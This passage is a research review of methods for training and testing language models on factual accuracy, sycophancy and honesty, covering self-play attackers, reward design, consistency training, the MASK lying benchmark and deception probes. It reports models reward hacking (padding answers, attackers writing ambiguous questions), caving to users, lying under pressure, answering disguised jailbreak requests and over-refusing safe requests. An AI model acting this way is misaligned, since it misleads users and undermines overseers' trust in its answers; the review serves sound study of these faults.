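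Training the attacker as well as the defender seems to help. When Lu and colleagues trained only the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct defender, its average score was 44.2%, compared with 49.5% when the attacker was trained too. The defender soon earned about 90% of the available reward, then its scores on two tests began to fall as it overfitted to the fixed attacker's questions.

The check matters even more. The next table, again for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separates the three tests with simpler questions from the four whose questions require combining several facts.

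| Training | Simpler questions (%) | Several facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check without unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, the training produced almost no improvement. The differences between results with different numbers of unrelated documents are less certain, because each average has a standard error of more than 1 point.

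Lu and colleagues added the unrelated documents because the attacker had learned to write questions that could be answered only from its own documents. Given the answer Otis Williams, it wrote the question "Temptations singer". The Temptations have had many singers, but only Williams was prominent in the attacker's documents, so the checker could get the answer. The defender searched more widely and answered David Ruffin, another Temptations singer, and the judge marked the reply wrong. Similarly, an attacker that had found five biographies could ask for the earliest-born person without saying that it meant only those five people. Unrelated documents make this trick less reliable, but they won't expose every ambiguity. Looking for other answers that fit the question would be a more direct check.

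Penalising the attacker for invalid questions didn't work. When Lu and colleagues gave it a reward of −0.1 instead of 0 for a question that failed the checks, its output became more random and it soon wrote almost no valid questions. The defender's reward kept rising because it was training on a pool of old questions.

### Questions that the defender never gets right

A reference answer can expose an error that the defender makes every time, which the spread of sampled scores cannot. In Search Self-play, the attacker earns the full reward for a question that the defender gets wrong on all five attempts. But the defender learns nothing from that question unless developers also fine-tune it on the known answer. If the question is ambiguous, this fine-tuning would teach the defender that one valid answer is the only one.

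Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, steer the attacker away from these questions. Their attacker writes questions from a document that the defender never sees, and extracts the reference answer from the text. If $v$ is the question's learnability, $p(1-p)$, over eight attempts, the attacker's reward for a properly formatted question is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The attacker's reward is 1 when half the defender's attempts succeed, about 0.37 when one in eight does, and about 0.04 when none do. The attacker therefore earns little reward for writing impossible or ambiguous questions, but also little for finding errors that the defender always makes.

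SPICE raised the average scores of four small models by 5.7 to 11.9 percentage points and outperformed R-Zero, which doesn't use documents, on all four. The tests cover mathematics and general reasoning, so the results are better evidence about reasoning than about factual accuracy. SPICE also has no separate check that the extracted answer is correct. Its questions have multiple-choice or short answers so that a simple program can compare them, and this format excludes most of what people ask an assistant.

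### False premises and faulty references

An attacker that starts from a true answer will seldom write a question with a false premise, such as "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" The right reply is that he won only one, but a model trained only on questions with true premises gets no practice in making such corrections. The attacker could deliberately write these questions by contradicting a fact from a document. The reference answer would then have to be the correction, and the judge would have to accept any clear statement of it. The attacker can also include a false premise by accident, and if the reference answer is a date, the judge will mark the defender wrong for correcting the premise.

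References also go out of date. One of the statements that Casper and colleagues' labellers marked as false was "Barack Obama is the current President of the United States", which was true until January 2017. Search Self-play uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but this probably does limited harm, because the defender practises finding answers and could search a newer source later. In SPICE the defender has to answer from memory, so an old document could teach it outdated facts. Putting a date in the question would solve much of the problem.

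Even a few faulty reference answers become a bigger problem as the defender improves. Suppose 3% of reference answers are wrong or incomplete and cause the judge to reject a correct reply. If the defender errs on 20% of questions, about 11% of the failures the judge reports are false alarms. If the defender errs on only 2%, about 60% of the reported failures are false alarms. An attacker that learns will make this worse if it can find the kinds of questions that have poor reference answers.

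### Long answers with many claims

Most questions to an assistant need a longer answer than a name or a date. A biography may contain 50 claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. If the attacker starts from a document, the judge can compare a longer reply with that document. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes this comparison with five yes-or-no criteria, including whether the reply invents details and whether it acknowledges what the document leaves unanswered. But a true claim that isn't in the document fails such a test, so the method suits questions about a given text better than general ones.

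The alternative is to split the answer into claims and check each against web search results, as the program VeriScore does, using language models for both steps. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of supported claims made answers shorter and less detailed. Under that reward, an answer with a single supported claim scores higher (100%) than one with 40 supported claims out of 50 (80%).

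Rewarding detail as well led to a different trick. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed a large number of true facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that the search results support. $B$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the last, and $B$ penalises off-topic answers.

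On six tests of long answers, training with this reward reduced the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points. The answers contained 23% more supported facts, and the judge preferred them to the original model's more than half the time. The tests used the original VeriScore and the training used a faster version, so the evaluation is not very independent of the reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a simpler reward that checks only whether an answer contradicts the retrieved documents. A model can't improve its chances of passing that check by padding its answer, but it can by being vague.

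Chen and colleagues trained on 4,000 prompts that Llama 4 had written in advance, without an attacker. An attacker rewarded for eliciting unsupported claims could easily succeed by asking about subjects that web pages hardly cover, because even true claims would lack support and count as errors.

### The reward for admitting ignorance

A judge that only compares a reply with a reference answer will mark "I don't know" as wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of scoring is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. A guess has some chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini,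 which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), looked at the tests on several popular leaderboards and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

The remedy is to give abstaining a score $t$ between 0 and 1, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right then does best to answer if $p>t$ and abstain otherwise. Keeping the score of 1 for a correct answer, but scoring abstaining 0 and subtracting a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, has the same effect, so $t=0.75$ corresponds to a penalty of 3. The right value depends on the stakes, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the prompt. When they did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as $t$ rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9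 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The same change would improve the attacker's incentives. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an attacker scores as much for asking a stranger's birthday as for finding a misconception, and birthdays are easier to find. With $t=0.75$, a defender that admits it doesn't know the birthday scores 0.75 and the attacker gets only 0.25, while a confident falsehood still gets the attacker 1. This gives the attacker a reason to look for questions that the defender gets wrong without realising it. It doesn't matter in this game that the reference answer can't show whether the defender believed what it said.

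The defender may learn to abstain from every question, just as it may learn to refuse every request in a game about harm. An attacker that learns will choose questions that the defender usually gets wrong, and abstaining is nearly always the best response to those. To counter this, the training would also need ordinary questions that the defender can answer.

Experiments without an attacker suggest that the reward for abstaining must be set carefully. *TruthRL* (2025) tried scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. The penalty led to more false answers, the positive reward led to too much abstaining, and 0 gave the best balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

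## Sycophancy, where two answers can be compared

Sycophancy is changing an answer to suit the user when the user has given no good reason to change it. For example, a model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may say Sydney if the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". The usual test is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer moves towards that opinion. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, because two prompts that set the same task but reveal different preferences should get the same answer.

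This comparison doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. A judge can see that "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ without knowing any geography, and on multiple-choice questions a program can compare the two letters. An attacker also gains nothing from a question that the defender gets wrong in the same way both times, so asking impossible questions doesn't help it.

A single pair of answers can mislead, though. A model that is evenly split between two answers will contradict itself on half of all pairs even if the user has no influence on it, and an attacker rewarded for any contradiction would look for such questions. A better reward compares rates over many samples:

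$$\Delta=P(c\mid \text{question with the opinion})-P(c\mid \text{question alone})$$

Here $c$ is the answer the user suggests. For the evenly split model, $\Delta$ is zero.

The wording of the neutral version matters too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tried the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't claim that B is correct. It still moved models towards B, by between a third and three quarters as much as a user insisting that the answer was B. Some apparent deference is therefore a response to seeing the letter, and a neutral version that mentions the same option would remove that part from the comparison.

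### How far an opinion should move an answer

Yao and colleagues separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far the user's opinion moves it. Let $p_0(a)$ and $p_0(c)$ be the probabilities the model gives to its own answer and to the user's suggestion before it sees the opinion, and $p(a)$ and $p(c)$ the probabilities afterwards. Then

$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(c)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{lead}-\log\frac{p(a)}{p(c)}$$

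The model switches to $c$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that seldom switches may therefore be hard to influence, or it may start with large leads. In the five families of open models that Yao and colleagues tested, training after the first stage multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, while accuracy mostly rose by only a few points. After that training, the models changed their answers less often when the prompt contained an opinion, but the push was no smaller.

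Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how large the push should be. Suppose a question has four options, and the user picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The user's opinion should reduce the lead by log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95. If the model gave 60% to A and 30% to B, its lead is 0.69 and it should switch when the user says B. If it gave 98% to A and 0.5% to B, its lead is 5.28 and it should stay with A. If the user guesses at random, their opinion should not change the lead.

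A user's bare opinion can be weak evidence, so a rule that it must never change the model's answer is a little too strict. But the opinion should matter least when the model is most confident. Many models violate this in conversation. When the user replied "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, OLMo-2 switched its answer on all of the fifth of questions where it had been most confident. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct switched on nearly all of its most confident fifth, and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct on about a quarter.

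Yao and colleagues found that models already defer to an opinion in the first prompt after only their first stage of training, while giving in to a plain "Are you sure?" mostly appears with later training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before training on human preferences began. Judges that reward flattery can add to the problem, but replacing them probably wouldn't remove it.

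### Pairs that should match and pairs that should differ

An invariance test is valid only if the answer should stay the same when the prompt changes. That is a reasonable expectation when the change only adds a bare opinion about a fact, but other changes ought to alter the answer.

| Change to the prompt | Good response | Fault if the model does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The user adds an opinion without support | Usually keep the answer | Caving |
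| The user adds a correct calculation or a sound source | Reconsider, and change if wrong | Stubbornness |
| The user claims to have written the poem | Keep the assessment, perhaps in a gentler tone | Flattery |
| Someone makes the poem worse | Lower the assessment | Praise for everything |
| The other person tells the story of a quarrel | Blame the same person as before | Siding with the narrator |

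The comparison is hardest to interpret when the user is right. In SycEval, one of the tests Yang and colleagues used, sycophancy is "regressive" when the user talks the model out of a right answer and "progressive" when the user talks it out of a wrong one. Yang and colleagues count only the regressive kind as a clear error. But a model that gives in to every objection will also give up many wrong answers, and doing so doesn't show good judgment.

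Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, regardless of which answer is true. By this standard, dropping an answer because the user insisted is unjustified even if the answer was wrong, while following a reliable reference book that happens to contain a misprint is justified.

An attacker rewarded only for changing the defender's answer would start supplying real evidence, because that is one of the best ways to change an answer. A defender trained to resist would then learn to ignore evidence. To prevent this, either the attacker may add only unsupported opinions, and someone has to check that it follows this rule, or the judge has to decide whether the evidence justified the change.

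Comparing two answers can't detect flattery that appears equally in both, as when a model calls every poem wonderful. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise such as "You are fantastic" separately from sycophantic agreement, because a model can flatter the user and still give the right answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts affirming a user's beliefs or self-image as sycophancy if it displaces the model's independent judgment, even when the model says nothing false, but excludes warmth and appropriate empathy. Detecting this kind of flattery requires an outside standard. ELEPHANT, another test that Yang and colleagues used, compares a model's advice with what people wrote in reply to the same questions. For poems, one could add clichés to a good poem and see whether the model praises it less.

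Accounts of personal conflicts have no neutral version, because whoever asks for advice tells the story from one side. ELEPHANT uses 1,591 pairs of accounts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each pair, the forum had cleared the original poster, and the second account retells the quarrel from the other person's side. A model that clears both narrators is probably siding with whoever is speaking. However, the test is most reliable when both accounts contain the same facts, because a retelling may leave out facts that counted against the second narrator, and a fair reader who saw only that account might clear them too.

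### The model's own answer as the target

Comparing two answers detects a failure, and one of the answers can also be used to correct it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and make an altered version in which the user prefers a wrong option ("I like answer A, but what do you think?"). They then train the model to treat the altered prompt like the clean one, in one of two ways.

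The text-level method, which an earlier group introduced, is ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers the clean prompt, and training makes it more likely to write the same answer to the altered prompt. The activation-level method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{altered})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

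where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ is the same quantity in the model before training. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, since the added opinion has no counterpart in the clean prompt.

Before training any model to match activations, Irpan and colleagues tested whether the approach could work by copying activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered one. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying activations from only one layer raised it to 65%.

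The training questions came from three public science and reasoning datasets, and the test was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested. In the DPO column, training made the clean answer more likely relative to the answer the model had given to the altered prompt.

| Model | Before (%) | DPO (%) | Text-level (%) | Activation-level (%) |
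|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both methods helped every model, though the activation-level gain on Gemini is within the margin of error. Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes choose the suggested option because of its own errors, so a perfect score isn't the right goal. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Using answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, which is a good reason to use a model's own answers instead.

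The same methods work on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. The team disguised requests from HarmBench, kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, and used the refusal as the target. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows.

| Test | Before (%) | Text-level (%) | Activation-level (%) |
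|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Safe requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Safe requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Text-level training nearly eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm but also made the model refuse many more safe requests. The two tests of safe requests have only about 100 prompts each, so their results are rough, but the drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be due to chance.

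One method can address both problems because in each, the model already responds well to the plain prompt, but irrelevant text changes its response. Consistency training extends the good response to more wordings, so nobody has to write or score a better answer. But it can't teach the model anything it doesn't already do on the plain prompt. If the model gives a false answer both with and without the user's opinion, training makes it give that answer more consistently.

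Irpan and colleagues used prepared alterations to prompts, without an attacker. An attacker could search for new wordings that change the defender's answer, and the training target would still be its answer to the unaltered prompt. This would work even when the defender gives a sycophantic answer to every altered prompt, which would leave reinforcement learning with no better answer to reward.

### Correct suggestions lose influence too

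A model should refuse to give a bomb recipe however the request is disguised, but it should sometimes follow a user's suggestion. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of consistency training, including the two above. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often.

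The next test used questions that a model got wrong on its own, with the user suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, or slightly more.

Gupta and colleagues regard this as a drawback, but that is debatable. The user gave no evidence and the model didn't know the answer, so by Shapira and colleagues' standard it had little reason to treat the two suggestions differently. The best argument for treating them differently is that recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. A suggestion can prompt the model to check something it had overlooked, and a model that has learned to ignore suggestions won't check. This argument matters less for multiple-choice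 questions, where the correct option is already on the list.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make the training selective, but failed. In one attempt, they tried to teach the model to keep right answers and accept correct suggestions by using the correct label to choose the training targets. This mostly weakened the training's effect overall. They point to another group's reinforcement learning method, which makes the suggestion correct half the time and always rewards the correct answer. Models trained this way kept their performance when the suggestion was right. But the method loses the main advantage of comparing two answers, because it needs an answer key.

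The position of the suggestion also mattered. In every training example, the suggestion came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt in testing, activation-level training removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. An attacker that learns would quickly find this gap. Varying the position during text-level training closed the gap, but on Llama it also halved the benefit when the suggestion came first.

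Consistency training can also make a sycophantic model worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, then applied seven methods that reward self-consistency. Each method reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs. This is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the sycophancy was deliberately trained in and five of the methods don't compare prompts with and without an opinion. Still, it fits the worry about flattery in both versions, since rewarding a model for agreeing with itself doesn't penalize a fault that is already consistent.

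### Pressure-Tune: the user is always wrong

Pressure-Tune uses known answers instead of the model's own. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) used school science questions from the ARC-Challenge collection to write conversations in which the assistant answers correctly and the user objects, proposing a randomly chosen wrong option. They gave OpenAI's o3 the correct answer and had it explain why the user was mistaken. They then trained smaller models on 11,190 of these conversations.

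The tests apply similar pressure. Whether the model's first answer is right or wrong, the user proposes a different answer that is wrong. Resistance is the share of conversations in which the model doesn't adopt the user's suggestion.

| Model | Resistance before (%) | Resistance after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
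| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 54.6 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 95.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 |

These are large gains, but a model that never changed its answer would score 100% on resistance. Zhang, Jia and colleagues write that Pressure-Tune preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, yet the user is wrong in all their training conversations and in all these tests. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed stable, but those questions contain no feedback, so they don't test whether the model still responds to valid corrections.

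The skill also transferred less well to opinions stated in the first prompt. When the user gave a wrong opinion along with the question, Llama 3 8B rejected it 26.3% of the time before training and 33.3% afterwards, whereas its resistance in conversation rose from 0.7% to 60.3%. Yao and colleagues found evidence that the two kinds of sycophancy have different origins, which would help explain the difference.

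### A3: a search for what triggers caving

A3, an automated agent for repairing faults in a model, comes closest to adversarial prompt search for sycophancy. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe a search that starts from a single example of bad behaviour:

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about what triggers the failure, such as a certain topic or way of objecting.
2. The agent writes 20 prompts that should trigger it and 20 matched prompts on which the suspect behaviour would be right. For sycophancy, the first 20 are mostly conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer. In the matched ones, the assistant's first answer was wrong and the user is right to object.
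3. The target model answers all 40. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the answers, and its instructions include which kind of prompt it is looking at and what a good reply would do.
4. The agent sees all the earlier hypotheses, example prompts and error rates, and proposes new hypotheses that differ from an existing one in at most two ways.

Ten rounds produced 50 to 60 hypotheses. A3 set some aside for testing and fine-tuned the target on the rest, mixed with ordinary training data. Over 30 attempts, it adjusted the mixture and the training settings to reduce caving without making the target reject valid corrections or lose general ability.

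Telling the judge what to expect makes its task much easier, because it only has to check whether the target gave in, not determine who was right. But the model that wrote the conversation then has to determine who was right. If that model treats a false statement as true, it will label a correct objection as misleading, and the judge will reward the target for rejecting that objection.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, the fine-tuned model gave in to the user on 5.3% of prompts from the hypotheses set aside for testing, and it wrongly resisted the user on 1.1% of the matched prompts. On a sycophancy test from another group, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

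The gap between 5% and 42% probably comes partly from how A3 made its own test. The held-out hypotheses differed from those in training, but all came from the same first example through small changes, and the same procedure wrote their prompts. The outside test has different questions and wordings, and may include kinds of pressure that the search never reached. The two tests also score answers differently, so the numbers don't measure exactly the same thing. The 5% figure is good evidence that the model learned to handle what A3 had found. The 26-point fall is better evidence of how far the repair extends, and it suggests that a large part of the problem remained.

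A3 does all its searching before fine-tuning, so it doesn't check for weaknesses that remain or appear afterwards. Running the search again on the repaired model, starting from the model's failures on the outside test, could reveal what the first search missed.

It is also hard to say how much the adaptive search contributed. Fine-tuning on an older public set of sycophancy data made Qwen worse on A3's tests and on the outside test, but Zhang, Sleight and Benton trained on that set with the settings that had worked best for A3's data. On Llama 3.1 8B, A3 reduced caving by only a little over 2 points. Llama lost other skills so easily that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them.

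### Training for both kinds of change

A3's matched cases train a model to accept a correction when the user is right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, study a related skill, accepting evidence. They call it unsupported yielding when a model gives up a right answer because the user asserts a wrong one, and rational updating when it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence.

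They trained four small models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of fact-checking questions.

| Trained to | Gives in to pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

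Training only for resistance made this model much more stubborn. Training for both skills kept most of the resistance without that side effect. Across all four models and four sets of questions, however, joint training improved both skills in only 9 of 16 cases. Three of the other seven cases involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded even before training.

In these tests, the user who merely asserts an answer is always wrong, and the reference note always supports the right answer. A model could therefore do well without weighing the evidence, by accepting anything that looks like a reference and rejecting anything that looks like an opinion.

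Shapira and colleagues show why that would be risky. They gave four recent models exam questions along with an unsupported claim, and varied the claim's stated source. The models followed false claims attributed to an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool more often than false claims attributed to the user, though only the label made those claims more credible. An attacker could exploit this by writing "a textbook says" before a false claim.

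Models that gave in less to users also followed sources less. In a mixed set of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to follow sources, even though the instructions didn't mention sources. Shapira and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both found that the two behaviours depend on overlapping parts of the models they examined, which helps explain why training for one so often affects the other.

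Seeking the user's approval doesn't seem to explain much of this sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

### Small gains in financial tasks

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy in questions about company accounts. A language model wrote a realistic profile of each user that conflicted with the correct answer. One profile described a senior analyst who had complained about any AI system that put Palantir's annual growth above 18%. Such profiles mostly reduced accuracy more than direct objections did. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 71% when the user rejected its answer, and to 24% when the prompt included a profile.

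Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 1,000 financial examples, half of them with misleading profiles added. Its accuracy with a profile in the prompt rose only from 36% to 38%, compared with 79% when there was no profile. When the profile arrived through a tool instead, accuracy fell from 32% to 31%. These differences are too small to show that the training worked. The dataset was small, and they trained on it only once and didn't search for the profiles that misled the model most, so the result is weak evidence about what a longer adaptive search could do. Having another model remove biased information from the prompt helped more, raising Gemini's accuracy from 24% to 61%.

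Some of the apparent sycophancy may be helpful to the user. One profile gives a simplified formula that the user's team uses to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The question asks for Amazon's figure, and the reference answer uses the standard formula. An assistant that uses the team's formula is wrong according to the reference answer, but it may have given the user the number they wanted. The best reply would probably give both figures and explain the difference.

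## Honesty, where the judge must know what the model believes

When a model changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney to suit a user, comparing the two answers reveals the switch but not what the model believed when it said Sydney. The user may have convinced it, or it may have still believed Sydney was wrong. Only the second would be a lie as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define it in *The MASK Benchmark*, which is making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true.

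Suppose someone asks a hotel's booking assistant whether the pool will be open in December, when it will be closed. The table shows five kinds of reply.

| Kind | Situation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The hotel's notes say the pool closes in December, and the assistant wants the booking | "Yes, it will be open." |
| Error | The notes are out of date and say the pool is open all year | "Yes, it will be open." |
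| Guess stated as fact | The notes don't mention opening dates | "Yes, it will be open." |
| Misleading truth | The notes say the pool closes in December | "Our guests love the heated pool." |
| Role-played falsehood | The user has asked for a comic scene about a crooked hotel manager | "Closed? Madam, this pool has never closed!" |

The first three replies are identical, so a judge that sees only the question and the reply can't tell them apart. A judge that is also given the right answer, as in factual training, would mark all three wrong but still couldn't identify which was the lie.

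The difference matters because each fault needs a different repair. Better notes would fix the error, admitting ignorance would fix the guess, and fixing the lie requires a model that tells the truth even when that loses a booking. A lie can also be true by accident. If the notes wrongly list the pool as closed, an assistant that promises an open pool to win the booking has lied, even though the pool will be open.

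Most of the research covers only outright false statements. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out deception by omission, so the remark about the heated pool would not count as a lie in their test.

### Asking with and without pressure

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, estimates what a model believes by asking when the model has no obvious reason to lie. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One example goes as follows:

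1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to make a false statement about the claim.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions that should reveal the same belief.
3. A language model reads each reply and records what it says about the claim. Vague replies such as "some people say" count as no clear answer.
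4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers. A mismatch counts as a lie. If the model dodged the question under pressure, or its neutral answers disagreed, the program doesn't count a lie.
5. The program separately compares the neutral answers with the truth, which gives a score for accuracy.

Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten leading models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to lie more. The scoring could explain part of that tendency, because the program counts a lie only when it finds a consistent belief, and smaller models gave inconsistent neutral answers more often. These models are now old, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer ones. Most follow the old pattern, but two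 are very accurate and clearly more honest than the trend would predict.

Step 2 repeats each question to help separate beliefs from guesses, assuming that a model gives the same answer each time if it believes it. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will give five matching answers only about 6% of the time. But a model that says yes on 80% of attempts will give five matching answers about a third of the time. If it then says no under pressure, the program records a lie, which would happen on about 7% of such questions even if the pressure had no effect. Consistency also can't separate knowledge from a firm misconception, or from a lie that the model tells every time.

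Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They too asked neutrally, applied pressure and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them. Many of the changed labels were for sycophancy, where the answers had probably just varied at random.

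### When the prompt changes the belief

Neutral questioning also assumes that a model keeps the same belief when the prompt changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give reasons to doubt this. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claims to be Qwen were honest.

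In other cases, the model seems to know that it is playing a part. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though Gemini was probably writing fiction and assuming the user would recognise it as such. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

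This weakens one of the main checks on MASK. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. That is good evidence that GPT-4o knew which statements were false, but a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statements weren't true.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from falsehoods that are more like a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. One can tell the two apart by changing the situation so that the falsehood no longer serves a purpose and seeing whether it disappears.

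### Reading belief from activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. To train one common kind, researchers show the model the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. Using it to detect other lies assumes that the same internal pattern appears when a model lies for other reasons.

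Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested that assumption on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A probe trained with a general instruction to be deceptive averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797. On MASK's questions about well-known facts, the general probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

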